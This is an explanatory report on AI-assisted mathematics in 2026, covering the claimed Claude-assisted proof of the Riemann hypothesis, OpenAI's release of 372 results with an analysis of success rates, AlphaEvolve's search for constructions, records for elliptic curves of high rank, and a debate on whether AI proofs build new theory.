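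Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians filled a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear the number theorist talk about the proof.

Alpöge's contribution is hard to measure. By his own account, he wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the search towards a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then went well beyond his guidance. It suggested the chain length of √x, and much of the theory that controls the chain lies outside his expertise. One reason he released only the Lean code was that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Still, he had planned since his student days to work on the problem, and he gave more mathematical guidance than OpenAI reports for Navier–Stokes.

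In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari (writing as Persiflage, 2026) thinks that Alpöge has been better than perhaps anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI systems, but he doesn't know how much of that is due to skill rather than access to better models and more computing power. He first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing the proof and takes it off the shelf. After a reader objected, he agreed that this made Alpöge sound too passive and admitted that he didn't know how to judge the achievement. It would help to know whether another mathematician could have done it with the same model, but nobody has tested this.

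The theorem's importance is much less in doubt. The Fields medallist James Maynard said the proof would be a milestone in the history of mathematics if it held up, and he was inclined to believe it would. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, calls it perhaps the most momentous event in modern mathematics. A month before the proof, Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, pointed out that nobody doubted the hypothesis. Proving it would make thousands of theorems that assume it unconditional, but people would still want to know why it is true.

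If Radziwiłł is right, many of those consequences had already followed from the October result. The step from 7/8 to 1/2 makes the estimates much sharper, but it may have changed less in the rest of number theory than the first step did. The October result, though less famous, could therefore be the more significant of the two in its consequences alone, though the Riemann hypothesis was harder and had received more past effort.

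Experts had also expected the hypothesis to remain unproved for much longer. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* reports that Tao said on a podcast in October that the problem was still beyond AI, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. In March he had expected such a proof to depend on a new type of mathematics or on linking previously unconnected areas. The proof came five weeks after the podcast. Mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in it, though the way it links distant areas may well count as a new connection.

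### Two results from December

Two shapes can match continuously, meaning that you can deform one into the other without tearing it, but not smoothly, because every such deformation creates a crease somewhere. In 1956 John Milnor found seven-dimensional shapes that match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that no such "exotic" spheres exist in four dimensions. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, an internal OpenAI model disproved it by constructing some in six papers dated 4 December 2026, and the main result has a Lean proof. The smooth conjecture is different from the original Poincaré conjecture, the Millennium problem that Grigori Perelman solved in 2002 and 2003.

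The VP versus VNP problem, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to evaluate a formula. Informally, VP contains the formulas that need relatively few operations. VNP is a larger collection that includes the permanent. OpenAI's August results had given new minimum sizes for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that the number of operations it needs eventually outgrows every fixed power of the size of the input, so that the two collections differ. In December, Quanta Magazine reported two proofs of the conjecture in *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*. The problem is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, but solving it doesn't settle P versus NP.

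### What is still open

Together, these results show that AI at its best is far more capable in mathematics than the Erdős problems had shown. There is no longer a well-defined level of fame or past effort above which AI has solved no problems. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such successes can no longer be explained by companies trying many famous problems and announcing the ones that happen to be easy for AI. His reason is that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one to watch.

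Yudkowsky's argument is a good answer to the charge of choosing targets after the fact, but it doesn't show how often AI succeeds on problems of this kind. The Millennium list doesn't give a success rate either. Six of its problems were open at the start of September and AI had helped to solve two by the end of November, but nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts that took. OpenAI's September run covered all six and solved only Navier–Stokes. It was a poor test of the other five, because the company moved agents away from them as soon as Navier–Stokes looked promising. Another company's model helped to prove one of those five, the Riemann hypothesis, ten weeks later.

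Solving a central problem also leaves related questions open. The claim that every zero is simple, meaning that it occurs only once, isn't part of the Riemann hypothesis. An October preprint listed in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) proved this for just over 67 per cent of the zeros. Of the remaining Millennium problems, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem appear to be open.

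The most important unsolved problem is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer that can quickly check a solution to a problem can always find one quickly too. It was still open on 3 December, and experts disagree about how close a proof is. Almost everyone believes the answer is no, and much of computer science depends on that. The significance of the Unique Games result does too, because the proof shows that beating 87.8 per cent on the network-division problem is NP-hard, but nobody has yet proved that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

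## OpenAI's release of 372 results as a sample

OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October 2026, including the Unique Games proof and the quasi-Riemann theorem. Most of the others got far less attention. OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried, which it had not done in August, so the release is a rough sample for judging how often one model succeeds and how important its successes usually are.

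### How OpenAI produced the results

OpenAI gave its internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Each group covers one problem or a few related ones, and counting papers instead of groups would almost double the number of results. For example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue on complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists several papers in the Unique Games group. One proves the conjecture, and others prove some of its best-known consequences without relying on it.

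Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. This left much less room for human steering than in the Navier–Stokes run. The quasi-Riemann theorem is an exception, since OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for it. OpenAI may also have run the same prompt several times on a problem, in which case the model's success rate per attempt was lower than its success rate per problem.

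OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computing costs between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results. The failures may have cost more, because a model that finds a proof can stop early. Even so, OpenAI may have spent no more on all 4,000 problems than the several million dollars it spent on Navier–Stokes.

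OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the company chose the problems. For the September run, OpenAI says it had picked all the open Millennium problems and "a few other high-impact problems". It can't have been so selective with 4,000 problems. ProofAtlas has one of the largest rankings of open problems by importance, and it includes only 1,273. Even if OpenAI tried all of those, about two thirds of its problems came from elsewhere.

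### From 9 per cent to 4 per cent

OpenAI's 372 results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent are presumably other kinds of progress, such as better bounds. Leech and colleagues also found that 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof.

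The success rate therefore depends on what you count:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Any result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |

The strictest measure would be the number of full solutions with complete Lean proofs. That number can't be calculated from the percentages alone, but it must be between about 19 and about 156, because the 63% and 42% groups must overlap by at least 5% of the 372 results and can't overlap by more than 42%.

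All these rates treat each group as one problem, though some groups settle more than one. For example, one group covers both the Harary–Hill and Zarankiewicz conjectures, which give formulas for the minimum number of crossings needed to draw certain networks. If OpenAI counted such conjectures separately among the 4,000, the rates are slightly too low. They are also too low if the company solved minor problems and decided not to publish the answers.

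A count of only full solutions can leave out important results and include unimportant ones. It might exclude the most celebrated result in the release, the quasi-Riemann theorem, because that theorem leaves the Riemann hypothesis itself open. It could also include "Snaky in 21 Maker moves", though few mathematicians would call that result important. The paper fully answers the precise question of whether the first player can always complete Snaky, a shape made of six squares, in a version of noughts and crosses on an endless board.

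### The earlier rate of 45 per cent

Leech and colleagues call the 9 per cent rate "insanely impressive", but note that it is lower than the 45 per cent rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, which they take from a post by the mathematician Elliot Glazer. Their summary doesn't give the number or type of problems behind the 45 per cent rate, so the two rates can't be compared.

A change in the problems could explain the whole difference. Suppose a model solves 45 per cent of a group of 600 promising problems and 3 per cent of another 3,400. It solves 270 in the first group and 102 in the second, or 372 out of 4,000. Using this same model, a company that tried only the 600 would announce a success rate of 45 per cent, and one that tried all 4,000 would announce 9.3 per cent.

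The rumoured 2 per cent for August has the same problem. The August results all concerned questions on which nobody had made progress for at least ten years, and OpenAI may have applied a looser standard in October, so the rise from 2 to 9 per cent in two months may not reflect rapid progress.

### Errors and shared foundations

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three papers was about Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, a test case for the Hodge conjecture.

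By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 proofs. These and the three withdrawals make up about 2 per cent of the 722 papers. Leech and colleagues consider this rate normal for research at the frontier, but it is a minimum, because nobody could read more than a small part of the release in four days. Further errors are likely among the 58 per cent of results without a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*.

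The withdrawals barely affect the success rate, which would fall only from 9.3 to 9.2 per cent even if they removed three whole groups. The greater risk is that an error in one paper could invalidate an important result in another. This is a real possibility for the result on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, one of the most prominent in the release.

The original problem, from 1900, asks for a method that can determine whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists, but the same question for solutions in fractions stayed open. They had hoped to extend the 1970 answer to fractions by finding a certain simple type of formula that picks out the whole numbers among them, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues report that the model's 62-page proof doesn't need such a formula. However,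 the proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. If either is wrong, the proof fails until somebody finds a way around the gap.

Four other papers in the release cite the quasi-Riemann theorem. It has a Lean proof, so it is a much safer foundation.

### Fields and types of result

The October release covered many more fields than the early successes on Erdős problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 37 groups in combinatorics, about 10 per cent of the total, and 40 in theoretical computer science, about 11 per cent. The other 295 are from the rest of mathematics, including number theory, algebra and geometry. It also highlights nine groups on logic and computability and eight on quantum computing, but these are selections, so they don't show each field's full share.

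This breadth makes it harder to argue that AI succeeds only in fields where problems are short to state and easy to write in Lean. But we can't tell whether the model is equally good in every field without knowing how many of the 4,000 problems came from each. Solving 37 combinatorics problems would be well above the model's average if it had tried 100 of them, but well below if it had tried 1,000.

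Counterexamples were also less common than the summer's famous results might suggest. Leech and colleagues count 78, or 21 per cent, and classify most of the rest as general proofs. Gowers had taken comfort in May from the unit distance result being only a counterexample, but the number of general proofs leaves little reason for that comfort.

### Is there still a long tail?

A few of the results are far more important than the rest. Leech and colleagues put at least three, less than 1 per cent of the release, at the level of a Fields Medal. According to TechSpot, OpenAI also reported advances related to three of the five Millennium problems then open, though The Straits Times notes that the release solved none of them.

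A much larger middle group comes below these. The apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 problems that ProofAtlas ranks as most important. If each of those 90 problems belongs to a different group of papers, the other 282 results, about three quarters of the total, fall outside the top 500.

Some problems outside the top 500 are still well known. The combinatorics results include a proof that rules out 5 as the answer to the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, one of the best-known questions in the field, leaving only 6 and 7. Others address Barnette's conjecture and Seymour's second-neighbourhood conjecture, which graph theorists know well. Most of the results matter much less than the best few, but the typical one is more significant than the early Erdős solutions were.

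The figures also suggest that the model did better on important problems than on the rest. It apparently solved 90 of the top 500, a success rate of at least 18 per cent, since OpenAI may not have tried all 500. At least 3,500 of the problems OpenAI tried were outside the top 500, and these produced about 282 results, a success rate of at most about 8 per cent. The gap would remain even if the 90 problems came from only 45 groups, since the rate on the other problems would then be at most about 9 per cent.

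Bloom's list of 68 selected Erdős problems gives a similar figure. GPT-6 Astra had left 63 of them unsolved. By 29 October, 12 of those 63 (19 per cent) had solutions, many of which came from this release.

If the long-tail view were right, we would expect the opposite, because neglected problems would be the easiest for AI to solve. There are several possible explanations. OpenAI may have put more computing into famous problems, as it apparently did for the quasi-Riemann theorem, or left its least interesting solutions out of the release. Important problems also tend to have a large literature, which gives a model more techniques to combine. Finally, language models produced the ranking, and it measures importance, not difficulty. These are good reasons not to conclude that important problems are easier for AI, but the numbers are still hard to reconcile with the claim that AI succeeds mainly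 on problems nobody has worked on.

### What OpenAI's choice of problems does to the answer

The mix of results depends heavily on which problems OpenAI chose to try. Models found apparent solutions to a little over half of the conjectures that Jenne and colleagues sampled at random from recent preprints. If OpenAI had also tried 10,000 conjectures of that kind and solved half of them, the release would have contained 5,372 results. The 90 from the top 500 would then have made up under 2 per cent of the total instead of about 24 per cent, even though the model would have been just as good at solving important problems.

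If OpenAI had tried only the top 500, it would have had far fewer results, nearly all of them on important problems.

So we can't use the release to estimate what share of the open problems AI can solve are important. It is better evidence of how many important problems AI can solve, because adding or removing easy problems would not have changed the count of 90. That count could be too high if some of the apparent proofs are wrong or answer a slightly different question. It could also be too low, because OpenAI may not have tried all 500, and most of the results came from only a few hours of computing.

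Outsiders can't repeat the experiment to check the success rates, because OpenAI has not released the model. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary systems. TechSpot reports that OpenAI declined, arguing that it needs such tests to develop better tools. But a list of the 4,000 problems would be enough for outsiders to work out the success rate for each field and level of importance without the model.

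## Improved bounds and explicit constructions

Many AI results raise the lower bound or reduce the upper bound on an unknown quantity without settling the problem. One of the two bounds is usually easier to improve because an explicit construction is enough. For example, you can show that a set with certain properties can have 512 points by listing them, but showing that it can't have 513 requires a proof about every possible set.

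Improvements vary enormously in importance. The table lists the main kinds in rough order, from least to most important.

| Kind of improvement | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later decimal of a constant | Ceiling in the minimum overlap problem, 2025 | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |
| A clearly better constant | Floor in the same problem, 2022 | 0.3564 | 0.3790 |
| A better exponent | Matrix multiplication, October 2026 | About 2.37 | 2.25 |
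| The first gain past a long-standing barrier | Integer multiplication, October 2026 | n log n | Slightly below n log n |
| A matching bound, which ends the question | Matrix multiplication, November 2026 | Between 2 and 2.25 | Exactly 2.25 |

A better constant factor reduces the work by the same proportion at every problem size, while a better exponent saves a larger proportion as the problem grows. Cutting the exponent of n from 2.37 to 2.25 divides the work by about 2.3 when n is 1,000 and by about 5.2 when n is a million, ignoring constant factors. The first improvement past a barrier may be too small to use, but it shows that the barrier was not a real limit. Once the lower and upper bounds match, neither can be improved.

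This ranking is not based on the results' consequences. The theorem that no zeta zero has a real part above 7/8 and the new method of multiplying integers were each the first result to get past an old barrier. The theorem sharpened estimates throughout number theory, but the multiplication method is useless for integers of practical size.

### Why search programs find records

Explicit constructions suit computers because a computer can often score a candidate quickly, even when a good one is very hard to find. For example, a Hadamard matrix is a square array of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. To check one with 668 rows, a computer compares 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes moments. But there are about 10<sup>134,327</sup> ways to fill the array, so nobody could find one by trying them all.

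Mathematicians conjecture that Hadamard matrices exist for every size divisible by 4, and 668 had been the smallest unsolved case since 2005. Liu records that on 12 August 2026 Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced matrices for all twelve unsolved sizes below 2,000. Each matrix settles the question for one size, but the conjecture covers infinitely many sizes, so no finite list of examples can prove it.

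In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to look for constructions. Its best-known result concerned cap sets, which are collections of points whose coordinates each take one of three values, with no three points on a line. The largest previously known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

FunSearch edited short programs that generate lists of points, rather than the lists themselves, and kept the programs that produced the best lists. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) that many of the best mathematical objects have a short description as code, whereas most mediocre ones don't. Searching among programs therefore avoids many messy candidates that are hard to improve.

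AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, appeared in 2025. It can rewrite whole files of code instead of a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needs thousands of calls to a language model instead of millions. It also does better with stronger models, which FunSearch did not. For most construction problems, it works like this:

1. A person writes a program that scores candidates. Setting up a problem usually takes up to a few hours.
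2. A language model takes some of the better search programs found so far and rewrites them.
3. Each new search program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far.
4. The programs that find the best objects are the most likely to supply material for the next round.

Language models are slow and expensive compared with ordinary code, which would normally put AlphaEvolve at a disadvantage when scoring a candidate takes little compute. AlphaEvolve avoids this by having the model write a search program, which can then try millions of candidates without the model.

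### What AlphaEvolve did on 67 problems

Georgiev, Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered the best known construction in most cases, found a better one in several, and fell short in some. Their paper also describes the failures, so it is better evidence than a list of records. But the sample favoured AlphaEvolve, which its developers designed mainly for problems where the goal is to find an object with a good score. It sometimes did poorly when small changes could not gradually improve a candidate.

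Some of the records were cheap to set. For one problem about an inequality in analysis, the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run a small language model many times, which cost a few dollars in total. The small model needed about twice as many calls as a stronger one, but the stronger one cost roughly 15 to 30 times as much per token. Running more searches in parallel beat the bound sooner but cost more in total.

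When a few dollars of computing can beat a published record, it's likely that nobody had searched very hard. Georgiev and colleagues accept that human experts could probably have matched some of their improvements with more traditional methods. They emphasise scale, since one team could work on dozens of problems without an expert in each.

The most interesting results came from using AlphaEvolve to search for one program that works for every size of a problem, rather than to improve a single record. It does this by scoring each program on a range of sizes. One example is Kakeya sets in spaces with finitely many points. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, and another DeepMind system, Deep Think, proved that it worked and derived a formula for its size. AlphaProof then wrote the proof in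 Lean.

A construction for the related Nikodym problem inspired a new paper by Tao. The small language model could not find the most elaborate constructions for that problem, so computing effort alone does not explain all of AlphaEvolve's successes.

### Five digits of the minimum overlap problem

In 1955 Erdős asked a question about splitting the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size. If you subtract every member of the second group from every member of the first, how few times can the most common difference occur? For the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} give the differences −2, −1, 1 and 2, so no difference occurs more than once.

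For large n, the smallest possible count is a fixed fraction of n, and the problem is to find the fraction. Any good way of splitting the numbers gives a ceiling. The ceiling has moved as follows:

| Year | Found by | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Jan Kristian Haugland | 0.382002 |
| 2016 | Haugland | 0.380926 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 |
| 2026 | TTT-Discover, an AI system | 0.380876 |
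| 2026 | SimpleTES, an open-source AI system | 0.380868 |

Ethan White proved the best lower bound, 0.379005, in 2022. AlphaEvolve's improvement therefore closed about 0.1 per cent of the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds, and all three AI systems together closed about 3 per cent. Haugland's 2016 improvement was nearly 19 times as large as the three AI improvements combined. White's was larger still, raising the lower bound from about 0.3564 and closing about 92 per cent of the gap then remaining.

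AI systems have broken the record on an Erdős problem three times, but that count gives a poor idea of how much changed. Comparing the sizes of the improvements is a little unfair to the AI systems, because improvements naturally get smaller as an upper bound approaches the true value, and nobody knows how far below 0.380868 that value is. But one person held the record for the upper bound from 1996 to 2025, which suggests that few others were competing for it.

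AlphaEvolve's usual method also can't produce a result like White's. The method scores candidate constructions, but raising the lower bound requires a proof that, for every way of splitting the numbers, some difference occurs fairly often.

People and AI have also improved on each other's records in other problems. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports that by September AI had overtaken a human record related to the twin prime conjecture. For the unit distance exponent, people improved on AI's result. The first AI proof gave no value for the gain, and people then supplied larger and larger ones. In both cases, who holds the record at a given time is a poor guide to who made the important advance.

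### Multiplying in fewer than n log n steps

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. For two numbers with n digits, that takes about n² steps, or a trillion when n is a million. Faster methods use the fast Fourier transform (FFT), a procedure that turns a list of numbers into another list from which you can recover the original. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, illustrates the method with 1,234 × 5,678:

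1. Write each number as a list of digits, and add zeros until each list has eight entries.
2. Apply the transform to both lists. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 337, which keeps the numbers small.
3. Multiply the first entry of one list by the first entry of the other, the second by the second, and so on. This takes eight multiplications, compared with 16 in long multiplication.
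4. Reverse the transform. The result is 0, 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52, 32, which are the column totals you would get from long multiplication. The last, for example, is 4 × 8.
5. Carry the tens from right to left to get 7,006,652.

The transforms take more work than they save with four digits, but they save a great deal with a million. An FFT has only about log n rounds, and each round handles every entry once, so the total is roughly n log n, or about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

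In 1962 Anatoly Karatsuba and Yuri Ofman published the first method for multiplying two n-digit numbers in substantially fewer than n² steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen came close to n log n steps and conjectured that n log n was the best possible. Martin Fürer got closer in 2009, and David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached n log n in a paper published in 2021, which many people thought settled the question.

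OpenAI's October release includes a method that takes fewer than n log n steps on numbers with n digits, for large enough n, by lowering the power of log n to slightly below 1. How much this saves depends on the new power. If the new power were 0.9999999999999, the method would save less than one part in a trillion on numbers with a trillion digits, where log n is about 40. Saving even 1 per cent would require numbers so long that log n itself had about 43 billion digits.

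In practice the method would be far slower than existing ones, because the formula leaves out enormous constant factors. Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic". Buterin thinks most, but not all, of the recent AI discoveries about algorithms are of this kind. The day after the release, Cook (2026) wrote in *Faster Fourier Transform* that the FFT was no longer the fastest method "in some VERY theoretical sense".

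People who write software for large numbers still build on older ideas. *Long rational and Gaussian integer multiplication* (2026) cites OpenAI's preprint, but its software library extends a family of methods from the 1960s.

The multiplication result matters more than a new decimal place in the minimum overlap problem, even though its numerical gain may be much smaller, because it refuted a conjecture that had shaped the subject since 1971. The new decimal place only changed an estimate that everyone expected to change.

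After OpenAI passed the barrier, search programs were again used to improve the bound. *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors* (Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı, 2026) cites a public website where contributors post successive improvements. One contributor described a record as "hill-climbed", meaning that a program had reached it through a series of small changes. These later gains may be much larger numerically than the first, but they add less to what people know.

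### Two questions with exact answers

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 41-page paper that goes much further on the Fourier transform. The transform breaks a signal into its frequencies. MRI scanners, audio software and mobile phones all use it (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT), an algorithm for computing it, in 1965, and since then nobody had known whether the factor of log N in the algorithm's running time was necessary for a signal with N samples.

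The new answer is that the minimum number of operations is N times the square root of log N, give or take arbitrarily small powers of log N. For a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. The formula ignores constant factors, so this doesn't mean anyone can make the FFT four times faster.

The theorem applies to linear circuits, where each step forms a weighted sum of two numbers that are already available, and which are the standard theoretical model for the problem. Someone outside OpenAI has rebuilt and checked the Lean version of the proof.

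The second paper released that day is about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, so doubling n makes the job eight times as long. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. You can divide a large matrix into four blocks and apply his method to the blocks, then to blocks within those blocks, and so on. Doubling n then multiplies the work by about seven, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

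| Exponent | Source | Increase in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Usual method | 8 times |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 times |
| About 2.37 | Best before October 2026 | 5.2 times |
| 2.258 | OpenAI, October 2026 | 4.78 times |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, October 2026 | 4.76 times |
| 2 | Long-standing conjecture, now refuted | 4 times |

Between 1990 and 2024, mathematicians lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication only from about 2.376 to about 2.371. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) cites an improvement from August that used AlphaEvolve and another, released on 5 October, that somebody made with a MacBook and a proof assistant. OpenAI's October papers then lowered the exponent by about 0.12, roughly 30 times the reduction between 1990 and 2024.

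The October proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) supplied an explicit algorithm later that month. The algorithm repeatedly applies one identity from OpenAI's paper that packs three polynomial multiplications into one. Its exponent is the same, so it would not count as a record, but somebody could write it as a program.

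The November paper proves that the matrix multiplication exponent can't be lowered below 2.25. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this refutes the long-standing conjecture that you can multiply matrices almost as fast as you can write down their entries. The proof is 111 pages long, and its Lean version covers only part of the argument.

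A search program scores one algorithm at a time, so it cannot prove that every algorithm needs at least a given number of steps, however many it tries. AlphaEvolve and similar systems have mostly contributed small improvements to constants and exponents. Language models writing proofs produced the first improvements past long-standing barriers and the bounds that settled questions.

### The race for elliptic curves of high rank

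An elliptic curve consists of the solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Number theorists study its rational points, where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. A line through two rational points usually meets the curve at a third, so a few points can generate many more. The rank is the number of independent starting points you need, in addition to a finite set of special points, to generate all the rest.

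Curves of high rank are rare and very hard to find (Quanta Magazine, 2024), and nobody knows whether the rank has an upper limit. To prove that a curve has rank at least 32, you can list 32 rational points and check that they are independent. Andrej Dujella's web page *Rank ≥ 32* does this for the current record in a few dozen lines. Proving that a curve has no further independent points is much harder. Costa and Lozano-Robledo (2026), in *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions*, note that determining the exact ranks of record curves depends on unproved conjectures, including the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

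| Rank at least | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2006 | Noam Elkies |
| 29 | August 2024 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| 30 | 2025 | Elkies and Klagsbrun |
| 31 | August 2026 | Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, with Claude |
| 32 | By 17 October 2026 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

Alpöge and Howell, a cryptographer, used an internal version of Claude to find an elliptic curve of rank at least 30, then one of rank at least 31. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #273* and *curve #302* date the submissions to 20 and 23 August. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, writes that their prompt was relatively simple, though both already knew a lot about elliptic curves.

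Only the rank-31 curve was clearly an advance. Bischoff describes both curves as improvements on a record rank of 29, but Costa and Lozano-Robledo list a rank-30 curve that Elkies and Klagsbrun found in 2025. The rank-31 curve was still remarkable, since the record had taken 18 years to rise from 28 to 29.

The new records attracted a great deal of effort. Ritik Jain and Li found more curves of rank at least 31 with smaller conductors, a standard measure of a curve's complexity. By mid-October the leaderboard's entry numbers had risen from 302 to 4,239. Entry 4,239 is the rank-32 curve, with which Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li overtook Claude's curve in less than eight weeks. They "have the record again", theHigherGeometer wrote on 17 October.

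Earlier progress may have been slow partly because very few people had the necessary tools. A common approach is to find a family of curves that nearly all have a fairly high rank, then search the family for members with extra independent points. *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (Elkies, 2026) gives formulas for such a family, whose members generally have rank at least 17. Elkies had done most of the work in 2006, without AI, but news of the AI-assisted records prompted him to write it up. Claude's success may therefore have helped other people compete with it.

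Specialists regained the record from an internal version of Claude, but this is weak evidence of a current limit of AI. Nobody has published how much computing each side used, and Alpöge and Howell's two curves came within four days of each other. The loss of the record shows only that nobody had produced a better curve with AI by October, and a longer search might have succeeded.

Mathematicians have also learned little from the race about whether ranks have a limit. Each new curve raises the highest known rank by one, but no upper bound is known. Even a curve of rank 100 would leave the question open. To settle it, mathematicians would need either a method that produces curves of every rank or a proof that one limit holds for all elliptic curves, and nobody in the race was searching for either.

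## Whether a solved problem adds to understanding

Mathematicians learned little about ranks in general from the race for elliptic curves, and some have a similar complaint about AI's solutions to much more famous problems. They accept that the proofs are correct and that the questions were important, but object that AI systems combine existing techniques and build no new theory. They also say that mathematicians valued open problems mainly for what they learned while trying to solve them.

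### Known techniques and new theory

A proof may only recombine methods already in the literature, or it may introduce new theory, meaning concepts or methods that nobody had before. New theory usually explains more than the problem that prompted it. In July 2026 Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI results had "consisted of applying known techniques". It said that developing theory "from whole cloth" to solve a problem would be a significant step forward.

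The unit distance disproof fits this description, since its main new step was to let the degree of the number fields grow. According to a comment on the disproof quoted in *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, the AI has "superhuman levels of patience" and a wide knowledge of technical machinery, and it often gets its most surprising results by following paths that a person might not think worth the time.

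*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an essay from 2026, sorts AI's advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The unit distance result belongs in both categories. People single out counterexamples because a patient search might find one without much insight into why it exists, but it isn't always clear what counts as one. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, illustrates this with Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. You could restate the theorem as refuting the claim that, however far you go, there are always more odd numbers that are not such sums, because it shows there is a point beyond which there are none, but nobody would call it a counterexample. Counting the counterexamples in OpenAI's October release therefore took some judgement, but they made up only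 21 per cent of the results, so the count would have to be badly wrong for them to be the majority.

Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, tried to explain why AI solutions recombine existing techniques. The essay appeared on 5 October, the day before OpenAI's release. He argues that a large group of current systems can try countless variations because they are trained on the whole mathematical literature and can run without rest. He credits Matthew Ballard with observing that the problems AI had solved were ones it could solve by "cobbling together available techniques".

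Avigad thinks training encourages this. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many chains of steps, and training strengthens the choices in a chain only if the whole chain succeeds. Avigad expects this method to produce superhuman cleverness but perhaps to miss creativity.

Avigad contrasts this with a lecture by Bernhard Riemann. In 1853 Riemann needed to give a lecture to qualify for a teaching post at Göttingen, and Carl Friedrich Gauss reportedly chose the topic Riemann was least prepared for. Riemann used the lecture to introduce the general notion of a manifold, a kind of space that can be curved and have any number of dimensions. His ideas became essential to Einstein's theory of general relativity decades later. Avigad argues that no training process could have evaluated Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too diffuse and came too late.

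This argument is good for theory that becomes useful only after decades. It is weaker for theory that a system needs to solve its current problem, because training would then reward the theory along with the solution. Avigad himself concedes that AI systems may have such insights soon.

### What specialists found in later proofs

Epoch AI's judgement from July also seems to fit the later proofs of the quasi-Riemann theorem and, so far, of the full Riemann hypothesis.

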